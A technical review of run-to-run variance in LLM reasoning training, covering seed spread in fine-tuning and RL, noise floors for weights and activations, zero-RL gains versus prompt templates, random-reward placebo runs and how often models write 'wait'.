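Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared training sets and schedules by how accurately the resulting models answered a Greek test of mathematics, commonsense and logic. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed.

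These runs trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with supervised fine-tuning, not RL. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The seed set the starting values of some of these matrices and the order of the data. The model answered a fixed set of 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so sampling added no randomness to the results.

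| Seed | Mean accuracy | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line | Median reasoning length, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 |

The range is 7.7 points and the standard deviation 4.4. Every difference that Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been interpreting was smaller than that range, including apparent gains from better data selection, a better training set and a changed schedule. They say that the control invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. (They withdrew several other findings for unrelated reasons, such as faults in their scoring code.)

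They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points for a test of this size. They seem to be comparing 3.4 with the 7.7-point range. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so training contributes about 2.5 times as much as sampling by standard deviation and more than six times as much by variance. But with only three runs, the 95% interval for the training standard deviation is very wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

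Most of the drop in the low run came from logic, which makes up a third of the mean and fell by about 20 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace these swings to a change in the model's default answer. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model now tended to answer "unknown". The model probably didn't lose reasoning ability, but anyone who saw only the mean score could easily conclude that it had.

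Reasoning length varied much less between runs than accuracy did, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Behavioural measures therefore aren't necessarily steadier than benchmark scores, and each measure needs its own estimate of run-to-run noise.

Detecting a real difference Δ at the 5% level, with a 90% chance of success, takes about

n = 2((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

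runs per recipe. With σ at 4.4, the largest single comparison in the project (6.3 points) would need about 11 runs of each recipe, and a 3.2-point difference would need about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither.

Among the existing runs, pooled together, six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6, and nine that went through a further phase with non-reasoning examples averaged 66.7. If the labels were interchangeable, a difference this extreme would occur with probability 0.0008. However, the two groups used different mixes of training-set versions, and comparing only models trained on the same version raises the probability to 0.125. The pooled runs give better evidence for an effect of the further phase than any single comparison does, but a balanced experiment is still needed.

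### RL runs repeated over seeds

Published RL runs have mostly shown a smaller spread. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve competitive programming problems. They varied how many tests a program had to pass to earn the reward, and repeated three of these settings with three seeds each, at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, the standard deviation of pass@1 was 0.2 to 0.5 points in the 32B results they quote, and about 0.7 to 1.0 at 7B. They sampled 10 responses per problem, so these figures include some evaluation noise.

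Their comparison of a loose and a strict reward at 32B is a good example of using a noise floor. The loose reward checked only small inputs, and the strict one checked every test.

| 32B model, mean ± standard deviation over three seeds | Loose reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 on LiveCodeBench | 61.7 ± 0.5 | 61.6 ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: program exceeds time or memory limit | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 8.7 ± 0.9 |
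| Hard problems: program is wrong or crashes | 37.5 ± 0.7 | 49.0 ± 3.3 |

The 0.1-point difference in pass@1 is well within the noise. The 8.6-point difference in programs that exceed their limits is about nine times its standard error, so the reward changed how the models fail. Replication like this is rare because it takes a lot of compute. One 32B run of this kind took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs.

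In *WinDOM*, Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated training noise from evaluation noise more cleanly. They trained a 2B model to click on the right element of a screenshot, running RL with three seeds from byte-identical copies of one cold-start checkpoint. They evaluated the same trained checkpoint three times with greedy decoding, on different GPUs, and got the same number of correct clicks each time, so the differences between seeds come from training alone. The best and worst seeds differed by 0.9 points on held-out examples similar to the training data, 0.6 on ScreenSpot-Pro (professional software) and 0.4 on OSWorld-G (operating-system tasks).

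Li Chen and colleagues conclude that, on every benchmark, this spread is smaller than their best model's lead over every model that had only a cold start or began RL late. This is true on ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G, where the best model leads its own cold start by 1.0 and 3.7 points, but not on the held-out examples of the training type, where both score 76.5. They also used test scores to choose which checkpoint of each run to report, so the cold-start figures may not come from the checkpoint where RL began.

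*SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the size of the test matters. Ma and colleagues trained 3B models to answer questions with the help of a search engine, using five seeds for each of three methods. For the two RL methods, the average over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across seeds. On PopQA, which has 14,267 questions, the standard deviation was 0.8 to 0.9 points, about twice the 0.4 expected from the random choice of test questions. On Bamboogle, which has 125 questions, it was 2.6 to 2.8 points, and the choice of questions would add about 4.4. A bigger test reduces both kinds of noise, but past a certain size most of the noise comes from differences between training runs.

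The third method in that comparison was fine-tuning on synthetic examples, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Ma and colleagues take this as consistent with fine-tuning being steadier than RL. Five runs can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.8, and the Greek fine-tuning runs varied far more than any of these RL runs:

| Repeated recipe | Runs | Spread in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greek reasoning, LoRA fine-tuning, 35B (Kirouane and Petrocheilos) | 3 | standard deviation 4.4, range 7.7 |
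| Code RL, 32B (Zheng and colleagues) | 3 per reward | standard deviation 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Code RL, 7B (Zheng and colleagues) | 3 per reward | standard deviation about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Screen-clicking RL, 2B (Li Chen and colleagues) | 3 | range 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Search RL, 3B (Ma and colleagues) | 5 per method | standard deviation 0.8 on the average of seven benchmarks |

For three runs, the range is typically about 1.7 times the standard deviation, so the screen-clicking runs vary about as much as the 32B code runs. The experiments differ in model, task, test and training method all at once, so we can't tell from the table which of these makes a recipe's results vary between runs.

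As a rough guide to R1's results, if σ_train on AIME were 1 point, the threshold for a difference between two separately trained checkpoints would be about 3.9 points, and the 4.1-point gap between Dev2 and Dev3 would barely exceed it. If σ_train were 4.4 points, the threshold would be about 12.5. AIME has only 30 problems, so it is probably noisier than most of the tests in the table, and the gap is weak evidence that Dev3's recipe is better. The first RL stage's 15.0-point gain exceeds its threshold, which would be only about 9 points even with a σ_RL of 4.4, because that stage started from a given checkpoint. R1-Zero's gain of 62.3 points is far above all of these thresholds.

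### When the measure is a list of hard problems

Some studies compare runs by which problems are hard for the model instead of by score. Evaluation noise can then account for most of the difference between runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.5B model with RLVR on 1,023 mathematics problems, using five seeds. It called a problem hard if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts, and measured the agreement between two lists of hard problems by the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

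With 32 attempts per problem, lists from different training seeds had an agreement of 0.751. Two lists from the same checkpoint, with nothing changed but the sampled responses, agreed at only 0.798. The shortfalls from perfect agreement are 0.249 and 0.202, so evaluating one model twice reproduces about 81% of the apparent disagreement between seeds. (This is a ratio of two shortfalls, not a share of variance.)

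This happens because a problem that the model solves 10% of the time can fall on either side of the cut-off by luck, whereas an average over 1,023 problems smooths out such accidents. Chakma and colleagues estimate that 8 attempts per problem, the number each problem got at a time during training, give an agreement of only 0.63. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts, though that figure is an extrapolation beyond the 128 they used.

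Extra seeds don't automatically help either. An earlier study combined five runs by keeping only the problems that earned some reward in every run. This rule left 74 of 292 candidate problems. When Chakma and colleagues instead kept every problem that earned some reward in at least one run, 228 remained. Single runs left between 145 and 150. Repetition reduces noise when researchers pool the attempts and apply the cut-off once, but requiring every run to meet the cut-off changes what they are measuring.

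### A noise floor for weights and representations

Researchers who study model internals often report how far RL moved the weights or the activations (the values a model computes as it reads a text). This distance is hard to interpret alone, because two RL runs from the same base also end up some distance apart. Comparing the distance RL moved the model with this noise floor requires at least three checkpoints, the base and one from each of two RL runs that start from it with different seeds.

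For weights, let L be the distance from the base to each RL-trained model, assuming that it's the same for both, and let D be the distance between the two RL-trained models. The cosine of the angle between the two weight changes is

1 − D²/(2L²)

A cosine of 1 means that both runs changed the weights identically, and a cosine of 0 means that the changes have no direction in common. We can think of each change as a part that every run of the recipe shares plus a part peculiar to the run. If the peculiar parts point in unrelated directions, the cosine estimates the shared part's fraction of the squared change. Say the base-to-RL distance is 10:

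| Distance between the two RL runs | Cosine | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.82 | most of the change recurs |
| 10 | 0.50 | about half recurs |
| 14.1 | 0 | none of it recurs |

Requiring the base-to-RL distance to exceed the distance between RL runs is the same as requiring more than half of the squared change to be shared, as the middle row shows. A change can fail this test and still contain a sizeable part that the recipe produces every time. Models with low overlap in weights can also behave alike, since different weight changes can have the same effect on behaviour.

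To compare activations, researchers should run all three models on the same fixed texts, because if each model processes its own responses, some of the measured difference comes from the text. They can then check whether an internal feature that differs between the base and one RL run also differs, in the same direction, between the base and the other RL run. If they count changed features, they should use the same cut-off to compare the two RL runs as to compare the base with an RL run. If 500 features pass the cut-off between the base and an RL run, and 400 pass it between the two RL runs, most of the 500 could be noise. Training an analysis tool, such as a classifier that predicts a property from the activations, also adds noise, so researchers should retrain the tool with several seeds.

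To claim that RL changes a model's internals differently from distillation, researchers need at least two RL-trained models and two distilled ones from the same base. Models trained with different methods have to differ clearly more than models trained with the same method. With only one model of each kind, a difference could come from the method or from chance variation between runs.

### Several cold starts, several RL runs from each

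In a pipeline with SFT and then RL, both stages add random variation. To separate the two sources, researchers can use a nested design, in which they run SFT with several seeds and then run RL with several seeds from each resulting checkpoint. The spread among RL runs that share a cold start gives σ_RL, the standard deviation that RL contributes. The averages for different cold starts will usually spread more widely than σ_RL alone would produce, and the excess gives σ_SFT, the standard deviation that SFT contributes.

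Suppose that σ_SFT is 3 points, σ_RL is 1 point and evaluation noise is negligible. Nine RL runs can then be arranged in three ways:

| Arrangement of nine RL runs | Standard deviation of the average final score, in points |
|---|---|
| 9 from one cold start | 3.0 |
| 3 from each of 3 cold starts | 1.8 |
| 1 from each of 9 cold starts | 1.1 |

Repeating RL from one cold start can't average out the random variation in the cold start itself, just as repeating an evaluation can't average out the random variation in a training run. With nine RL runs in total, using a separate cold start for each gives the most precise average, but the results can't show how much of the variation came from the cold starts and how much from RL.

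Nesting also shows whether the effect of RL depends on random variation between cold-start runs. The low-scoring Greek run, which left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, might gain far more from RL than the other two simply by learning to include it. This difference would not show up if all the RL runs started from only one of the better checkpoints.

The screen-clicking experiment repeated only the RL stage, so its ranges can be used to judge the effect of RL from that cold start, but not to compare cold starts. Li Chen and colleagues also made a cold start with a different teacher, and after RL the two models averaged 66.3 and 65.2 on three outside benchmarks. They never varied the fine-tuning seed, so we can't tell whether the 1.1-point difference is larger than a change of seed would produce.

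Kirouane and Petrocheilos made the opposite mismatch and erred toward caution, by judging RL gains against the spread between fine-tuning runs. They later ran RL from one of their fine-tuned checkpoints, with one seed and four different rewards. Three rewards for properties such as correct answers and proper format raised accuracy from 73.7 to between 77.0 and 77.2, while a random reward left it at 74.0. They treat the gains as noise because they are smaller than 7.7 points, the range they found when repeating fine-tuning. But all four RL runs started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so the gains should be compared with the spread between RL runs from that checkpoint. Nobody measured that spread, and it may well be smaller. The gain could be real, although much of it may come from better formatting, since the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to between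 2.5% and 5.6%.

A stagewise release normally has one SFT run and one RL run, so it can't be used to estimate σ_SFT or σ_RL. This is true even of OLMo 3, a fully open model family with a public checkpoint after every stage, because each series of checkpoints comes from a single training run. Outsiders can evaluate two checkpoints repeatedly and use the resulting interval to judge whether they differ, which may be enough if they want to know how a particular model behaves. But they can't learn from these evaluations whether the same RL recipe would produce the difference again.

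If a release also includes checkpoints from within a stage, the variation among them can partly substitute for repeated runs, without further training. In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues pretrained ten 1B models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. The variation among the last checkpoints of a single run correlated strongly with the variation between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. This is a reasonable way to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but a high correlation doesn't make the two spreads equal in size, and the experiment covered pretraining, not RL. Neighbouring checkpoints also share almost all of their training history. If a model has settled on answering "unknown" to most logic questions, its last few checkpoints will probably all do so, and their small spread won't show that a run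 with another seed would have turned out differently.

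## Zero-RL on open base models: scores, reflection and the word "wait"

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL directly on a base model, so an SFT stage can't explain what changed. But zero-RL doesn't remove the effects of pretraining, which may have included reasoning text, and the measured gain depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Several groups have since run zero-RL on smaller open models, where outsiders can examine both problems.

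### The open runs

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each run used about 8,000 problems from the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH, with difficulty matched to the model. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Zeng and colleagues left out DeepSeek's format reward because strict format rules hindered base models that follow instructions poorly. The table gives seven of the ten results.

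| Base model | GSM8K, before and after RL | MATH-500, before and after RL | Average of six benchmarks, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7, 79.2 | 13.6, 23.0 | 10.6, 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 28.4, 78.5 | 19.4, 39.6 | 11.3, 29.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6, 92.0 | 43.6, 70.6 | 27.6, 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.7, 49.5 | 15.8, 34.4 | 12.1, 20.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.2, 91.7 | 64.6, 78.2 | 40.3, 55.2 |
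| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.5, 90.2 | 63.6, 80.2 | 37.2, 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9, 95.9 | 68.6, 82.4 | 45.9, 61.9 |

The average score rose for all ten base models, by 8.8 to 22.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score doubled, but the model still solved no AIME 2024 problems with one attempt at each, so easy problems accounted for much of its gain.

Open-Reasoner-Zero trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on about 57,000 questions. It used PPO, an older RL algorithm that normally estimates advantages with a second, learned model instead of by comparing the responses in a group.

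In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) produced Oat-Zero by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the three hardest levels of MATH for 27 hours on eight GPUs. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of the 30 problems. They modified GRPO because they had found that it favors long wrong answers over short ones. The original divides each response's contribution to the update by its length, so a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets four times the penalty per token of one with 2,000 tokens. When they removed this division (and another, by the standard deviation of the rewards), responses stopped growing without limit and wrong answers became much shorter. Some of the growth in response length may therefore come from dividing by length, though people often take longer responses as a sign that a model is learning to reflect.

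### What the prompt costs the base model

Liu and colleagues tested the same base models with several prompts, including the R1 template, which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and the Qwen-Math template, which is the chat format of Alibaba's mathematics models.

| Score on MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base, R1 template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Base, Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
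| Base, four worked examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| Base, bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Oat-Zero, after RL | 74.2 | 80.0 |

Oat-Zero's RL used the Qwen-Math template, and measured from there, the 7B model gained 29.4 points. Measured from the bare question, it gained 11.0. If B_t is the base's score with the training template, B_best its score with the best prompt, and R the score after RL, then

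R − B_t = (R − B_best) + (B_best − B_t)

For the 7B model, the 29.4-point gain is the sum of 11.0 and 18.4 points. The template had lowered the base model's score by 18.4 points, which deleting the template would have recovered. Both 29.4 and 11.0 are correct measurements, but only the 11.0 points are an improvement on what the base model could already do when prompted well.

The template matters less on AIME 2024, where the 7B base solved 5 of the 30 problems with the Qwen-Math template and apparently 6 with the bare question, while Oat-Zero solved 13. (The published table has 0.2 for the bare question, but the table's average is correct only if that score is 20.0.) A single attempt at each problem is a noisy measure, but a gain of seven problems is hard to attribute to the template.

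Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math saw questions joined directly to their answers in pretraining, which would make a bare question the prompt format closest to its training data. By contrast, the R1 template made Llama and DeepSeek base models more likely to answer at all, and DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template. The R1 template therefore probably helped V3-Base, and R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6% on AIME is less questionable than those of Qwen models.

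Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three templates and four sets of questions. Starting scores differed widely, but with a suitable question set, RL brought the model's average on five benchmarks to about 40% with each template. With the Qwen-Math template, the best result came from training on grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on much harder tests. Easy problems can't have taught the model competition mathematics, so RL was probably reinforcing methods it already had. With the R1 template, which suits this model badly, narrow question sets led to lower final scores.

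Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, later evaluated many open zero-RL models, each with its own training prompt. Three of the runs started from Qwen2.5-7B. (General-Reasoner is another open zero-RL project.)

| Run from Qwen2.5-7B | Base on MATH-500, with the run's own prompt | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Reasoner | 61.6 | 75.6 | 14.0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 48.2 | 77.2 | 29.0 |
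| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 13.2 | 81.8 | 68.6 |

The final scores differ by at most 6.2 points, but the largest gain is almost five times the smallest. Someone who compared only the gains would badly overestimate how much better one RL recipe is than another.

Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model shows the largest gain, from 10.8% to 91.4%. Its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 50.4% in the same study with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt, and 68.6% when Zeng and colleagues used greedy decoding. The gain is therefore 80.6, 41.0 or 22.8 points, depending on which base score is used. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the 10.8% score is partly due to the template.

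Pass@k has the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues found that zero-RL raised the pass@k of Mistral-Small-24B by 13 to 30 points for k up to 128, and concluded that RL does more than reorder answers the base model would have given anyway. This is decent evidence, but a badly prompted base model can ignore the question in most of its attempts, which also lowers pass@k.

Pretraining also affects how much RL adds. Liu and colleagues applied one RL recipe to Llama-3.2-3B and to two versions with extra mathematical pretraining. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 3.3 to 6.8 for the original, from 6.0 to 14.8 after pretraining on mathematical web text, and from 0.1 to 20.7 after further pretraining on questions joined to answers. The differences in the final scores therefore come from the bases (or from chance, since these look like single runs). Some of the last gain may be recovery from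 a template mismatch, because the RL used the R1 template and this base had been trained on questions without a template.

### Random rewards as a placebo

Even a well-prompted base model is an incomplete control, because an RL run rewards correct answers and also trains the model for hundreds of steps on its own text in the requested format. Researchers can control for this extra training with a placebo run, which uses the same recipe and base model but assigns rewards at random, for example by a coin toss for each response. The score after true rewards minus the score after random rewards estimates how much the information about correctness added.

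*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 study by Rulin Shao and colleagues, drew attention to this control. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and true rewards raised it by 29.1. By that comparison, correctness feedback would account for only 7.7 points of the gain. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025.

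Random rewards help even though a coin toss gives every response an expected advantage of zero, so the pushes towards and away from any behaviour should cancel out on average. *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to GRPO's clipping, which stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible. Common tokens can therefore rise more freely than rare ones, so training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code, which works well for it.

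Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue instead that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. They gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

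Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the RL runs. True rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards only help Qwen retrieve memorised answers.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math's training data included MATH-500 problems, but weaker evidence that this explains the gain from random rewards, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model. Contamination also raises the base model's score, so it inflates the RL effect only if RL makes memorised answers easier to retrieve.

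The template may be a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the apparent RL gains of Qwen2.5-Math-7B mostly restored the performance it already had without a template. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen-Math template lowered this model's MATH-500 score by 18.4 points, close to the 21.4-point gain from random rewards. The studies used different set-ups, so the similarity could be a coincidence, but a run that only taught the model to handle the template could produce a gain of about this size.

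Other work suggests that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are, and that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports random-reward RL on an OLMo 2 checkpoint, using strings of random tokens in place of problems. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The paper attributes this to the instruction drawing out useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. It reports the same pattern for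 Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Random rewards don't always help. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek experiment, they left accuracy almost unchanged. The gain from random rewards depends on the model, the prompt and the test, so researchers have to measure it for their own training recipe. They should also use several seeds, because the direction in which random rewards push a model is partly due to chance.

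### Reflection before RL

DeepSeek described an "aha moment" during R1-Zero's training, when the model began to write "wait" and reconsider its steps. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with the R1 template and found that the model already did this before any RL. Its responses included "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and a suggestion to verify the conditions of the problem. Nearly all the other base models tested also wrote self-reflections. Liu and colleagues counted a question as showing self-reflection only when both a keyword search and a second language model found it in the same response, which filters out many false positives.

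R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, though its correct responses were also about eight times as long. Liu and colleagues compared R1-Zero's reflective and unreflective answers to the same questions, and in nearly half the cases the reflective ones were no more accurate. A model may reflect more when an attempt is going badly, so this doesn't show that reflection is useless. But more reflection isn't enough to explain R1-Zero's higher scores.

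### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues measured how often 120 finished models used the word "wait", and did the same for earlier checkpoints where developers had released them. They sampled answers to MATH-500 problems and counted every spelling of the word per 1,000 tokens, so longer responses don't automatically give higher figures. They treated the word as nearly absent when its rate was below 0.05.

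| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| RL on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

The study reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18 zero-RL runs, but its detailed table gives 41.4 for all 18 and 42.9 for the 17 in which the word "wait" stayed nearly absent. Many of these gains are inflated because the prompt template lowered the base model's starting score, but even the smaller gains came without the word. Open-Reasoner-Zero's 32B model wrote "wait" 4 times in 2.4 million tokens. The models didn't switch to "hmm" or "hold on" either. In Kou and colleagues' own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost every sentence opener of this kind was "however".

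Models trained on reasoning traces usually write "wait" much more often than zero-RL models do. The clearest comparison is among three models descended from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, trained with RL alone, almost never writes "wait". R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained with SFT alone, writes it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, and QwQ-32B, trained with a cold start and then RL, writes it 4.42 times. Kou and colleagues count one trace-trained model as an exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which uses "but" and "perhaps" more often and writes "wait" only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens.

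That exception seems to depend on the stricter cut-off of 0.5 for trace-trained models. The contrast is clear when both groups have the same cut-off, whether 0.05 or 0.5. At 0.05, the counts would be 1 of 18 for zero-RL and 14 of 14 for trace training. At 0.5, they would be 0 of 18 and 13 of 14.

OLMo 3's public checkpoints show that "wait" became common in one model before any RL. The 7B model wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of the main pretraining stage, 4.03 times after mid-training, which included reasoning traces, and 4.94 times in the finished base model. The checkpoints don't show which training examples caused the increase, and human annotators judged only 15 of 27 sampled uses after mid-training to be genuinely reflective. Newer base models often use the word too. All four Qwen3.5 base models in the study write it about once or twice per 1,000 tokens, so anyone who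 counts "wait" after running RL on them needs to compare the result with the base model's own rate.

Only General-Reasoner's zero-RL run on Qwen3-4B acquired the word "wait". The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues resampled the trained model with different settings and seeds, and the rate stayed between 0.14 and 0.37, so sampling luck doesn't explain the increase. The same recipe on Qwen3-14B ended at 0.04, just below the threshold. In Kou and colleagues' own RL run on Qwen3-4B, the rate rose briefly to 0.08 before ending at 0.03. They suggest that the word was latent in this base model because Qwen3's pretraining had a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data. That is plausible, but nobody outside Alibaba can check whether those data included reasoning traces.

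The 18 runs cover a narrow range of base models, with 17 starting from Qwen models and one from Mistral-Small-24B. Kou and colleagues left out SimpleRL-Zoo's runs on Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B because their own evaluation gave much lower accuracy than the developers had published, or cut off too many responses. This probably doesn't matter much, since the count without this exclusion rule is 22 of 23. The comparisons are observational, apart from an experiment that introduced the word "wait" by fine-tuning. Models that learned from traces differ from zero-RL models in their data, recipes and often developers.

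The study does not include R1-Zero, which could be a second exception because its use of "wait" rose sharply during training. Liu and colleagues found the word in V3-Base's answers but did not publish its rate. If the rate was below 0.05, then RL made a nearly absent word common in the best-known zero-RL run. Kou and colleagues' runs lasted only 400 steps, far fewer than R1-Zero's, so the difference could come from longer training as well as from the base model.

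The study shows convincingly that distilled models such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B can use "wait" often without RL on the student. It can't rule out that RL on the teacher, or on a model before it, made the word common.

### What RL did to the word in OLMo 3

OLMo 3 RL-Zero is a zero-RL run from the finished OLMo 3 base, so the model already wrote "wait" when RL began. Its use of the word rose from 4.9 times per 1,000 tokens to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to 12.4 by the end of the run. The share of uses written as "Wait" followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became nearly twice as common, and sentences that began with the word shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1.

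On one problem that the model solved throughout training, "wait" appeared 10 times in the base model's answer and 36 times in the final checkpoint's. The base model used it to question a result, while the final checkpoint also used it to restate values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

The size of the increase depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, which makes sampling less random than the 1.0 used for the main figures, the final checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens and the base model wrote it 5.1 times. At this setting, 29.1% of the final checkpoint's responses reached the length limit, so many of them had probably fallen into loops.

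The increase also depends on the RL recipe, even from a single base. Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO recipe from the same base for 400 steps, without a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The word's rate fell to 0.81 times the base's rate, whereas the released run had reached 1.58 times the base's rate at the same step. A version with a small penalty gave an unclear result. Each recipe was run only once, so another seed might narrow the gap.

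A higher rate could mean that the model notices more errors, or only that it uses the word more freely. To find out, Kou and colleagues took the opening steps of correct solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error in it. Each checkpoint then continued both versions, and they recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate H is the share of faulty openings that the word followed, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of correct ones. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for studying how well people detect things, combines the two rates into two measures:

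d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies. A higher d′ means the word better separates errors from correct steps. The criterion c is lower when the model writes the word more often, whether or not there is an error.

| "Wait" after the opening steps | OLMo 3 base | After RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 47.1% | 73.7% |
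| False-alarm rate F | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

RL raised d′ by about two thirds, so "wait" became a better signal of arithmetic errors as well as more frequent. If RL had only made the model write the word more freely, both rates would have risen and d′ would have stayed the same. The result surprised Kou and colleagues, who had predicted before the main run that false alarms would rise without any gain in sensitivity. When RL followed SFT in OLMo 3's main reasoning model, both measures changed much less.

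Even after RL, "wait" is weak evidence of an error. Half of the openings in the test contained an error, far more than in ordinary solutions. If 5% of steps were wrong and the rates in the table held, only about 11% of the base model's uses of "wait" would follow an error, and about 13% of the final checkpoint's. Anyone who monitors a checkpoint's reasoning by looking for such words would need to measure these rates for that checkpoint.

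### Checking without the word

A model can check its work without writing "wait", so counting the word can miss checking that RL taught. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label the behaviours in their models' responses. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B already checked their work often, and their behaviour changed little during RL. For Mistral-Small-24B, the share of responses with verification or backtracking rose from almost none to about half. Kou and colleagues found only 7 matches for "wait" in 1.5 million tokens from the same trained model, and the few genuine uses came after the final answer. If GPT-4o's labels are right, RL made checking common in a model that rarely did it before, and the model expressed that checking in words other than "wait".

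Labels from a language model can mislead, though. For OLMo 3 RL-Zero, Kou and colleagues compared two language-model judges with human experts on how often sentences revise an earlier step. The experts labelled 60 sentences without knowing which checkpoint each came from.

| Who labelled the sentences | Revision rate, base | Revision rate, late in RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 1.3% | 15.9% |
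| First judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Second judge, gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revision became half as common during RL according to the first judge's labels, but much more common according to the human labels. The two judges agreed with the experts about equally well on individual sentences (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.64 and 0.71). The first judge got the trend wrong because many of its mistakes were false detections in the base model's text. The human figures are rough because they rest on only 60 sentences, and the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

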